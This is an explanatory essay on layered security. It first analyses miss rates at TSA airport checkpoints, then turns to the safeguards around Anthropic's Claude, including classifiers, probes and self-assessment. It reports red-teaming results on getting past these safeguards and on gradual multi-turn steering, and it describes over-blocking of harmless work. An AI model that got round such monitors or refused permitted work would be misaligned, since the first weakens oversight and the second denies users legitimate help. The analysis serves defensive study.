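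To represent Israeli security, they put air marshals on every flight and raised the rate for behaviour detection officers from 1% to 50%, because Israeli staff question every passenger. This raises the total to 96.6% and halves the attacker's chance of success. The 50% is a guess, though not an outlandish one, since it is close to the earlier estimate for questioning plus a search, which was based on Ormerod and Dando's trial.

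Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate by a former head of TSA that Israel spends roughly ten times as much per passenger as the United States. Matching it would raise annual US spending from about $10 billion to $100 billion. They doubt that a gain of a few percentage points would justify the increase.

### Which layers are worth their cost?

Stewart and Mueller also use the model to estimate the value of each layer. They remove the layer and calculate how much the attacker's chance of success rises, then multiply that increase by their estimates of the cost of a successful bombing ($25 billion) and the probability of an attempt (15% a year). Dividing the result by the layer's cost gives the benefit per dollar.

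They count only the part of each layer's budget that goes towards disrupting bombings, and leave out the parts they attribute to deterrence or preventing hijackings. Because the estimates are so uncertain, they accept any layer that returns at least 33 cents per dollar spent.

| Layer | Annual cost, in millions | Reduction in attacker's chance, in percentage points | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
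| Passengers and cabin crew | $0.75 | 2.8 | $140 |
| FBI-led task forces and police | $125 | 2.3 | $0.69 |
| Patrol teams | $20 | 0.37 | $0.69 |
| Dogs | $32 | 0.37 | $0.44 |
| No-fly list and prescreening | $45 | 0.37 | $0.31 |
| Checkpoint and document checks | $900 | 3.5 | $0.15 |
| Intelligence | $362.5 | 1.2 | $0.12 |
| Behaviour detection officers | $50 | 0.07 | $0.05 |
| Air marshals | $105.5 | 0.07 | $0.02 |

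Air marshals and behaviour detection officers are not cost-effective under any plausible assumptions. Even if the air marshals' contribution and the cost of an attack were both doubled, air marshals would return only eight cents per dollar spent. Stewart and Mueller estimate that TSA PreCheck, which gives lighter screening to passengers whom TSA has vetted in advance, saves money while slightly improving security.

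The conclusion about the checkpoint is much less certain. The checkpoint reduces the attacker's chance of success more than any other security layer in the table, but it is also by far the most expensive. Stewart and Mueller suggest that it would pass their test if TSA could match the lower costs reported for private screening companies.

The result also depends on the assumption that the layers fail independently. If the other ten layers before boarding failed completely against a skilled group, but the checkpoint and document checks kept their usual detection rates, removing those two would raise the attacker's chance of success by 7.6 points instead of 3.5. The benefit of the two layers would then be about 32 cents per dollar, almost enough to pass. The model does not include data on which layers catch people whom the others miss.

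In *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security*, Stewart and Mueller (2014) had applied similar methods to extra protection for airport terminals, such as vehicle checkpoints and blast-resistant glass. They found that attacks would have to be much more common to justify the expense.

### What TSA knew about its own layers

TSA has access to secret test results that academics don't, but it still lacks data on some of its own measures. Of the six that GAO examined in 2017, TSA had data on how well four worked: passenger prescreening, checkpoint screening, checked-baggage screening and dogs. It had none for behaviour detection or for air marshals, on whom it spent about $800 million in fiscal year 2015.

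Some of the existing data couldn't be used to estimate a miss rate. TSA reported that its prescreening programme had checked all of the more than 816 million passenger records it received in a year, but TSA had no way of measuring how often the programme failed to recognise somebody on a watchlist. GAO also judged some covert-test results for checkpoints and dogs unreliable.

TSA had no measure of deterrence for any layer. Air marshal officials pointed out that nobody had hijacked a US airliner since 2002, but had no specific evidence that air marshals were the reason. TSA had also not compared the cost and effectiveness of all its layers together. Its software could compare some combinations of checkpoint and baggage measures, using experts' opinions where there were no data, as with behaviour detection.

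GAO recommended that TSA look for ways to measure deterrence and compare costs and effectiveness across the whole system. It has since closed both recommendations as implemented. Between 2018 and 2021, TSA studied how attackers might change their plans in response to security measures, and it now considers cost and effectiveness when deciding how to fill gaps. These changes improved how TSA makes decisions, but they haven't produced a public joint miss rate.

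TSA had also tried to simulate the whole system with the Risk Management Analysis Tool, which it developed with Boeing. The tool simulates how terrorists choose and plan attacks on domestic aviation and how often they succeed, based on estimates of their resources, abilities and preferences. TSA used it to estimate how much different security programmes reduced risk. RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the tool in 2012.

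Stewart and Mueller quote RAND's finding that the tool describes "just the relative risks, or changes in magnitude of risk". Like the security enhancement factor, it could suggest that one arrangement was better than another, but it could not estimate how often either would fail. RAND concluded that the tool could only partly meet TSA's needs.

Even the relative results may have been unreliable. A news article by Cynthia Hodges, *New RAND report finds TSA risk calculation numbers don't add up*, quotes RAND as saying that the tool needed more precise inputs than intelligence or research "can credibly provide". It also reports that adding air marshals in the simulation made hijackers more successful. This account is second-hand, but it illustrates how a detailed model can have so many uncertain inputs that nobody can tell whether a strange result is a real effect or an error.

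### Every alarm leads to the same pat-down

TSA later commissioned a narrower model of the passenger checkpoint, which Dillon, Burns and John (2018) built and describe in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis*. They considered three types of weapon, each either on the passenger's body or in a cabin bag, and 32 combinations of security measures. Experts chosen by TSA estimated how often each measure would raise an alarm and how often staff would then find the weapon. They gave low, middle and high estimates for each probability, so that the model's result could reflect their uncertainty.

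The model assumes that alarms are independent and that a passenger gets at most one pat-down, however many alarms she sets off. The second assumption limits what extra machines can achieve. In one published example, a metal detector alarms on 30% of threats and the pat-down that follows finds half of the weapons, so the checkpoint detects 15%. Adding a trace detector that alarms on 99% of threats raises detection to about 50%. More machines cannot raise it above 50%, because the pat-down still misses half.

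Testing each machine together with its pat-down and then multiplying the miss rates would hide this limit. Suppose two machines each alarm on 90% of threats, independently, and a pat-down after an alarm finds 60% of the threats. Each machine with its pat-down misses 46% of threats, and multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 21%, but the real rate is 41% because both machines rely on the same pat-down.

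Dillon and colleagues also found that each extra measure tended to add less than the one before, and that its value depended on the type of weapon and the other measures already in place. They therefore advise against adding the same equipment everywhere. The differences between combinations of measures were often small compared with the uncertainty about all of them.

That uncertainty was very large when it involved people's behaviour. In an illustrative scenario, an attacker has already passed the checkpoint, people in the gate area have a 60% chance of stopping him, and people on the aircraft have another 60% chance. He succeeds 16% of the time on average, but including uncertainty about how people would react gives a plausible range of 5% to 60%. Stewart and Mueller give no such range for their 93.1%, even though they assign a single rate to passengers in much the same situation.

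The consequences of an attack are uncertain too. Dillon and colleagues consider indirect losses of $6.3 billion to $46 billion reasonable for the first year. Using the higher figure in Stewart and Mueller's calculation would raise the checkpoint's benefit from 15 to about 27 cents per dollar, still less than the 33 cents their test requires.

### How much of this safety comes from the checkpoint?

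The dispute was still going on when TSA turned 25 in November 2026. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier says the most important improvements since September 11 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they have to fight back. He calls much of the rest "security theater", a phrase he coined to describe TSA.

Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, replies that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way, and that future attackers could use guns or explosives instead of knives. He believes the security theatre has a robust system behind it.

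They are partly talking about different threats. A locked cockpit door can keep out a hijacker but can't stop a bomb, so Stewart and Mueller left doors out of their model. For bombings, they estimate that passengers and crew reduce the attacker's chance of success by 2.8 percentage points, and the checkpoint and document checks by 3.5. Both contributions matter on these estimates, but the estimates depend on rates that Stewart and Mueller chose, so they can't settle the argument.

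TSA defended its record by citing the thousands of prohibited items its officers find each year. That count doesn't give a miss rate, and Rahmanan points out that it is unclear how many of the finds prevented an attack.

Price's best evidence concerns deterrence. The United States introduced universal screening of passengers and their bags in January 1973, and hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Screening wasn't the only cause of that fall, but if it accounted for even half, it prevented about a dozen hijackings in a year. Stewart and Mueller's 93.1% figure doesn't include this effect, because it covers only attackers who have already decided to attack. A checkpoint with a high miss rate could therefore still prevent many attacks.

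Price also wants more recent tests, because technology and procedures have changed since the government findings that critics cite. New tests could improve the estimate of the checkpoint's miss rate, but ordinary tests wouldn't measure deterrence, because testers go through the checkpoint no matter how formidable it looks. Researchers whom GAO interviewed suggested letting testers choose how to attack, to see which layers they try to avoid.

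## Where do airport layers fail together?

One cause weakened more than one layer of airport security in the attempt to bomb Northwest Flight 253 on its way to Detroit, and in several other cases. Kair (2010), who ran TSA's security operations at the time, described the attempt in *A layered approach to security*, then repeated TSA's claim that its layers' value is "multiplied" in combination. There are at least five such shared causes, and they need different remedies. Adding another layer of the same kind rarely helps much.

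### Detectors with the same blind spot

Two detectors that respond to the same property miss the same threats, however well each one works. Before body scanners became common, for example, US officers could follow up a metal detector's alarm with a hand-held wand, which also responds to metal.

In a hypothetical airport, 80% of threats contain metal, and every passenger goes through two metal detectors. Each detector misses 5% of the metal threats and all of the non-metal ones, so its miss rate is 24%. Multiplying the two miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 5.8%, but the true figure is 20.2%.

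| Added to the two metal detectors | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.2% |
| A third metal detector | 20.01% |
| A different machine that misses half of all threats, metal or not | 10.1% |

The third metal detector is far more accurate than the other machine on metal threats, but it contributes almost nothing.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) describes the Detroit device as nonmetallic. The flight left from Amsterdam, so TSA did not run the checkpoint, but US checkpoints had the same weakness. TSA planned at the time to use body scanners only for secondary screening, so a passenger who didn't set off the metal detector would usually not have gone through one.

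GAO reported that after the attempt, TSA raised the number of scanners it planned to buy from 878 to 1,800 and decided to use them for primary screening where it could. Using them for primary screening matters as much as buying more, because the scanners can then check passengers who don't set off the metal detector. A scanner might still have missed the Detroit device, but it would have had a chance of finding it.

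Layers can also share an assumption. Before September 2001, the rules for checked bags and the training for cabin crew both assumed that attackers wanted to live. The 9/11 Commission explains that airlines could hold a suspicious passenger's bag until he had boarded, which is a good defence only against a bomber unwilling to die. Crews learned to accommodate hijackers and get the aircraft down safely, because long hijackings had tended to end peacefully. A hardened cockpit door would have added a layer, but crews following this strategy would have opened it, and the Commission concluded that it would have made little difference.

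One way to find such gaps is to list every threat beside the layers that could stop it. Any threat with only one kind of detector beside it needs a second kind. In 2004, Congress required TSA's parent department to make such a list for aviation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Aviation Security Policy, Strategy, and Mode-Specific Plans*. The list is secret, so outsiders can't judge how good it is, and it works only if its writers take each threat seriously. Government analysts had imagined a suicide hijacking in 1999 but largely dismissed it as unlikely, according to the same source.

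### One decision that weakens several checks

TSA uses prescreening to decide how strictly to check a passenger at later layers. If it puts the wrong person in PreCheck's expedited lane, several checks on that person become weaker at once.

Suppose three independent checks each miss 20% of threats in the standard lane and 40% in the expedited lane. Then 0.8% of threats (0.2³) get past all three checks in the standard lane, and 6.4% (0.4³) do in the expedited lane. Doubling each check's miss rate makes the combined miss rate eight times as high.

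The effect on the overall joint miss rate depends on what share of attackers get into the expedited lane. If 1% do, the rate rises from 0.8% to about 0.86%, which could be acceptable if it lets officers concentrate on everybody else. If half do, it rises to 3.6%. Stewart and Mueller's favourable estimate for PreCheck therefore depends on prescreening rarely letting attackers into that lane, and an adaptive attacker will try to get in.

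DHS's inspector general described one such mistake in March 2015. TSA's risk assessment had given expedited screening to a traveller who had once belonged to a domestic terrorist group and been imprisoned for serious crimes. An officer at the checkpoint recognised the traveller from news coverage and alerted a supervisor, who told the officer to let the traveller continue through the expedited lane. The case involved no attack, but it shows how a prescreening decision can override an officer at a later layer who has noticed something wrong. Roth (2016), the inspector general at the time, told the Senate that TSA's use of its risk assessment rules, including its management of PreCheck, was "problematic".

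A fourth check would help somewhat, but if the expedited lane weakened that check too, it would miss 40% of the remaining threats instead of 20%. Sending a random tenth of expedited passengers to the standard lane would reduce the expedited lane's joint miss rate only from 6.4% to 5.8%. Keeping one of the three original checks at full strength for everyone would halve that rate, to 3.2%. Officers also need the authority to move a passenger to the standard lane when they have reason to doubt the prescreening.

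### Alarms that lead nowhere

A layer can detect a threat and still not stop it if the flag doesn't lead to effective action. If a layer flags a share *d* of threats, and a share *a* of those flags lead to an action that stops the threat, its real miss rate is 1 − *da*. When *a* is zero, the layer stops no threats, even if it flags all of them.

On 11 September 2001, *d* was fairly high. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*, prescreening selected ten of the 19 hijackers, including nine of the ten on the two American Airlines flights. (Martonosi and Barnett counted nine in all.) At least three of the four aircraft therefore carried a hijacker whom prescreening had selected. But the system apparently chose Mohamed Atta, the hijackers' leader, at random. Ten out of 19 is 53%, well above the 30% that Stewart and Mueller assumed for the checkpoint.

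But *a* was zero because selection affected only a passenger's checked bags, which the airline either screened for explosives or kept off the aircraft until the passenger had boarded. Selection had once also required a closer search of cabin bags, but the 9/11 Commission reports that this requirement ended in 1997, mainly because of concerns about discrimination and delays.

A check-in agent was also suspicious of two of the hijackers, but the 9/11 Commission found that this, too, only led the airline to hold their bags. The computer and the agent judged passengers differently, but both triggered the same irrelevant step, so a better profile or a more perceptive agent would only have produced more flags. Searching each selected passenger and his cabin bags would have been more likely to stop the hijackers, provided that the rules also let staff confiscate any weapon they found, which the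 rules at the time often didn't.

Warnings about the Flight 253 attacker, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, didn't reach the checkpoint before the attempt. The White House (2010) found that US intelligence agencies knew of him but that he was not on the government's terrorist watchlist. Feinstein and Bond, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that officials had disregarded a parent's warning and that some intelligence "never reached the proper places".

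Border officials compare passengers with watchlists before a flight leaves for the United States, and then check the names against a larger database. Truthdig's *White House Releasing Details of Flight 253 Security Issues*, quoting the *Washington Post*, reports that the second check turned up the father's warning while the aircraft was in the air. Officials could plan to question the son when he landed, but it was too late to stop him from boarding.

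Investigators disagreed about why the warnings had so little effect. Nextgov's *Analysis, not info sharing, blamed for intell failure* (2010) reports that the White House review blamed analysts' failure to connect information they already had. CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11* reports that the Senate committee thought some of the problems with collecting and sharing intelligence before September 2001 remained. If the information never reached analysts, agencies should share more of it, but if analysts already had it, sharing more would give them even more to read. Either way, a second watchlist compiled from the same reports by the same process would probably have left the attacker out too.

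The Senate committee counted 14 failures and concluded that the attack failed only because the bomb malfunctioned, according to Government Executive's *Senate probe finds 14 failures in Christmas bomb attempt* (2010). Fourteen independent safeguards that each failed half the time would all fail together only once in 16,384 attempts, so it would be strange to treat these failures as independent. The count doesn't prove that they had a common cause, however, because investigators who start from an attack will look for failures, and several of the 14 may have been steps in one chain.

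Warnings about the screening system itself can also go unanswered, and another covert test would be of little use if nobody acted on the last one. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a classified report on TSA that DHS's inspector general issued on 1 November 2025. The inspector general's office wrote to the department in December, February and March asking for a response, but had received none by early March.

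In all these cases, the most useful change is to decide in advance who must act on an alarm, what they must do, and by when. Tests should then continue after the flag until someone stops the simulated threat, because the 2001 system would have scored fairly well on a test that ended when the computer selected a passenger.

### Routes around the checkpoint

Checkpoint layers can't stop someone who doesn't go through the checkpoint. GAO notes that airport workers can reach the area beyond it through TSA's checkpoint or through other access points, which the airport operator secures.

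If a share *s* of threats come through the staff route, the airport's overall miss rate is (1 − *s*) times the checkpoint's joint miss rate, plus *s* times the staff route's. For example, if the checkpoint misses 1% of threats, the staff route misses 50%, and 5% of threats use the staff route, the airport misses 3.45% of all threats. Adding a layer that halves the checkpoint's misses would reduce this only to about 3%, and even a perfect checkpoint would leave 2.5%. Halving the staff route's miss rate would reduce the total to 2.2%. Improving the checkpoint helps even less when attackers adapt, because it makes the staff route more attractive to them.

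The main layer on the staff route is a background check. Roth (2016) testified that TSA and airport operators must vet workers before giving them badges for unescorted access to secure areas. The vetting covers links to terrorism, criminal history and the right to work in the United States.

DHS's inspector general reported in November 2026 that some airports had issued badges before vetting was complete. Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026) describes a worker who received a badge on 27 November 2023. TSA sent the airport operator a "Do Not Issue" notice on 13 December because it couldn't verify the worker's right to work in the country, but the operator didn't revoke the badge until 24 May 2024. Nothing in the report suggests that the worker was a terrorist or had committed a crime, but the badge would have stayed active even if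 the notice had been about terrorism.

The auditors examined 4,658 inspection records from fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and found that TSA didn't consistently carry out the follow-up inspections it required after an airport issued a badge too early. Violations lasted as long as 1,082 days. TSA took seven enforcement actions, none stronger than a warning notice or a request for a corrective plan. It imposed no penalty in 19 other instances, and the auditors couldn't determine the outcome of one more. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that about 20 airports were involved.

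These figures don't give a miss rate for vetting, because the government redacted key numbers from the public report and most workers with early badges were presumably harmless. But the problem is long-standing. Bureaucracy Times' *Fifteen Years of Airport Security Warnings, Reforms, and Familiar Failures at TSA* (2026) traces warnings about vetting back to 2011, and Roth reported that covert tests in January 2012 had found significant weaknesses in controls on access to secure areas.

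A more thorough background check wouldn't help if the airport handed over the badge before the result arrived. It would be better if the badge system couldn't activate a badge until TSA had cleared the worker, and if it deactivated the badge when TSA withdrew its approval. Physical checks would also help, because they don't depend on the paperwork. TSA expanded random screening of airport workers after an incident in March 2007, according to the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG, 2008). Random checks would catch only a small share of threats, as they do with passengers, but a worker who can get past the vetting can't count on avoiding them.

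### Relying on someone else's check

People may also take less care when they think somebody else will catch their mistakes. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure, because each guard may leave the work to the others and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Each new guard could also be a traitor. If each one had a 0.1% chance of being a traitor, doubling the force from 100 to 200 would raise the chance of having at least one from about 10% to 18%.

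This differs from a shared blind spot because the layers' misses can be independent. Suppose an officer misses 10% of threats when she knows that nobody will check her work. If a second officer joins her and both relax until each independently misses 30%, together they miss 9%, which is barely better. If each misses more than about 32%, the pair does worse than the first officer did alone. An officer's miss rate measured alone therefore may not hold when she works as part of a stack.

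Experiments outside airports support the idea that people are less likely to act when they think others could. In a 1968 study, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that only they could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

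A more recent experiment comes closer to screening. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, a miss rate of 16%, while people working after the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of 34%. Multiplying the robot's miss rate by that of people working alone would therefore have predicted less than half the true joint miss rate. The people working after the robot still took their time and looked at nearly all of each board, so a supervisor might not have noticed any difference.

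It is much less clear how often this happens at checkpoints. Officers are trained, face covert tests and know that a miss could be disastrous, unlike volunteers looking for faults in circuit boards. Many also have no obvious colleague to rely on, since the officer who examines a passenger's bag isn't checking the same thing as the one who operates the body scanner. No public trial seems to have measured whether officers miss more when they know that another layer will follow. A high miss rate in covert tests wouldn't settle the question, because people also miss more threats when threats are rare. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could show all the officers the same set of images and tell only half the officers that a colleague would look next.

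The inspector general has documented organisations, though not individual officers, relying on each other's checks. DHS OIG's *TSA Can Improve Aviation Worker Vetting* (2015) found that TSA relied on airport operators to check workers' criminal histories and right to work, but had limited oversight of how they did it. TSA's own vetting depended on the details that airports sent, and thousands of records were potentially incomplete or wrong. TSA also had to deny thousands of credentials because it couldn't verify applicants' immigration status, even though the airports had said these applicants had passed. TSA's check was therefore worth having, but it is unknown whether the airports would have been more careful without it.

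If people are less careful because they rely on the other layers, adding a reviewer could make matters worse. It might help more if each person recorded a decision before seeing anyone else's and was scored separately. Airports can already score officers individually by projecting fictional threats onto X-ray images, because the software records which officer missed which threat. An airport could also avoid telling officers which bags will get a second look.

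## Which safeguards surround a deployed AI model?

AI developers put checks at roughly the same points as airports do: before a user asks for anything, while the model works on an answer, and after it sends the answer. Anthropic has published figures for several of the layers around its model, Claude, so we can follow one request through them. Many of these figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests and safeguards for two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

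### Checking the account

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which relaxes some of these safeguards. The application process screens the organisation rather than its prompts, and does so before the organisation gets access. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

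OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, planned something similar for its GPT-6 Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and other defenders would follow. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

These account checks work like TSA's prescreening and have the same weakness, since approving the wrong applicant relaxes several safeguards at once. The system card's cybersecurity chapter gives no miss rate for Anthropic's vetting, and OpenAI's overview gives none for the company's flags.

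### What the model refuses by itself

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. A model trained this way can draw on the whole conversation so far and refuse as it writes its answer. This safeguard needs no second model, so it adds almost nothing to the running cost.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's refusals with the other production safeguards switched off. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Some were harmful, and others were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects.

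| How testers reached the model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| API, with no system prompt | 5.33% | 0% |
| claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.34% |

Other companies' software uses the model through the API. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, the system prompt includes safety instructions. Misses were about an eleventh as common on claude.ai as on the API, but false alarms were more common. Companies that use the API can write their own system prompts, so neither row necessarily describes the refusals their users will see.

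The 5.33% may look worse than it is, because Anthropic graded strictly. Many of the answers it counted as misses concerned illegal drugs and discouraged their use, but included too much practical detail.

However, these tests used single requests, and long conversations can be harder. In child safety tests through the API, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 99.9% of single harmful requests, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered towards harm. On claude.ai, it did so in all of them. Anthropic graded the two kinds of test differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a miss rate measured on single requests shouldn't be used for long conversations too.

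### From two guard classifiers to one

Trained refusal fails if a user persuades the model to cooperate. Guard classifiers are separate from the model, so they may still object.

Anthropic's first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, the other checked the answer as the model generated it, and either could block the exchange. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a written "constitution" that sets out which content is harmful and which is acceptable.

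*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved on this. The original pair of classifiers increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. A classifier that reads only the answer also lacks context, as an officer would if she heard a passenger's replies but not the questions. Anthropic therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer alongside the prompt. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but it required 50% more computation than the pair.

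### A cheap screen and a costlier check

Most exchanges are harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. Anthropic solved this with a two-stage design, in which a screen that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the compute-heavy classifier.

The cheap screen is a *linear probe*. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

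score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the set of activations, *w* is the set of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe scores the exchange after each token (a word or part of one) and averages over recent tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger an alarm.

Each example used to train the probe had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with harmless text. Standard training would teach the probe to score those beginnings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the points in an exchange where the probe scored harm as most likely, so it could still score a harmless beginning as harmless.

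The probe needs little computation because it uses activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a guard classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%, and uses the result to decide whether to block the exchange.

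Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the system marked about 500 for refusal. The second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges the probe escalated. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%, since some of the 500 were presumably real threats.

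### How much better is the new design?

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
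| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, starting with a small classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in the extra computing required, which Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1%. The first stage has to use little computing because it examines every exchange. In the third design, the small first-stage classifier used a third as much computing per exchange as the larger one, but the larger one examined only a tenth of exchanges. The small classifier therefore accounted for about 77% of the computing used by the two classifiers.

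The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. In their own comparison, the pair had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and two of the designs had lower rates than the final one.

The evidence on serious weaknesses is thin too, because testers found so few. Suppose each attempt has the same small, independent chance of revealing one. If the final design were no stronger than the third, testers would still find at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were no stronger than the original pair, they would do so about 12% of the time. Encouragingly, though, no attack on the final design got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

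None of these counts is a miss rate, because most attempts in such a test are failed drafts of an attack. The closest figure comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get past safeguards, where about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe was the only safeguard. That figure doesn't measure how well the probe would work against people who adapted to it and kept trying.

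### Secondary screening without the queue

The two-stage design works like secondary screening at an airport. The share of threats it stops is *C* × *p₂*, where *C* is the share the probe escalates and *p₂* is the share of those the second stage blocks. This is Martonosi and Barnett's formula with *p₁* set to zero, because the probe can't block anything on its own.

As a hypothetical example, if the probe escalates 98% of threats and the second stage blocks 90% of those, the system stops 88.2% and misses 11.8%. A better second stage can't recover the 2% that the probe let through, just as a swab can't catch a bag that the X-ray officer wrongly cleared.

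The probe and the classifier are therefore two steps of one layer. Multiplying their miss rates would be a mistake, because an attacker doesn't face two separate barriers. The design does save money and reduce false alarms.

Escalating a prompt has some advantages over a pat-down. Sending 5.5% of 3 million daily passengers to secondary screening would require 165,000 searches a day, but a computer can escalate the same share of prompts without adding staff. The system also uses the probe's score in its final decision, whereas most US airport checkpoints in 2007 couldn't combine their machines' readings.

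### Cybersecurity, and the price of caution

Fable 5.1 uses a similar two-stage design against cyber attacks, but its probe escalates any traffic it identifies as related to cybersecurity, while Cunningham and colleagues' first stage looks for attempts to get past safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first stage as a topic filter, which for biology is a fast model that checks whether the content concerns biology. A topic filter is simpler to build, but it probably sends more harmless traffic to the second stage.

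Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, meaning they reached the top of the scale. This is a good result, but the test can no longer show which threats the classifiers still miss. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July, an updated classifier for the earlier Fable 5 blocked over 99% of attempts to use a technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers only one method of attack, and the classifier may do much worse on others, just as an explosives detector that meets the standard for one explosive may do much worse on other explosives.

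When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A false alarm therefore often means a weaker answer instead of none. False alarms can still lower performance noticeably. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyber attacks.

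Anthropic acknowledges that it has chosen a wide safety margin that will block some harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, after the model's release, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky work in areas such as virology. This suggests Anthropic thought most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, as you would expect when real threats are rare.

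These classifiers cover a few especially dangerous subjects, so a request about illegal drugs may go through fewer layers of screening than one about a nerve agent. This is true even though drugs accounted for most of the difference in refusals between Fable 5.1 and Anthropic's previous model.

### Reading the conversation afterwards

Some misuse is visible only across a whole conversation or several conversations. A layer that reviews conversations later can't undo an answer the model has already given, but it can lead to action that prevents similar answers.

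*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way Anthropic detects misuse. After each response, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to generate only a few more words.

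Fable 5's self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The corresponding miss rates of 22% and 6% are measured against the stronger classifier, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed.

A false-alarm rate of 1% would be hard to accept in a layer that blocks requests, but is more tolerable in one that sorts conversations for review. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations are harmful. Self-assessment would flag 78 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most serious cases.

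O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the reviewer is the same model that may just have been talked into cooperating. A separate classifier may understand less, but nobody has spent the conversation trying to persuade it. This concern is reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has still found large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

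Later review also requires keeping a record of requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, according to CMOtech UK. It hoped to detect misuse spread over several requests and reduce false alarms. Some business customers don't want a developer to keep their data. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since introduced a system that it considers as protective as keeping no data, while still letting it police misuse.

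Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn a user it suspects of a violation, or to slow, limit, suspend or end the user's access. The policy does not give a rate of mistaken bans. A ban applies to an account, so the person behind it may be able to open another.

### When the model wants to act

Suppose a company asks Claude, working as an agent, to free up space on a server, and Claude proposes to delete a folder.

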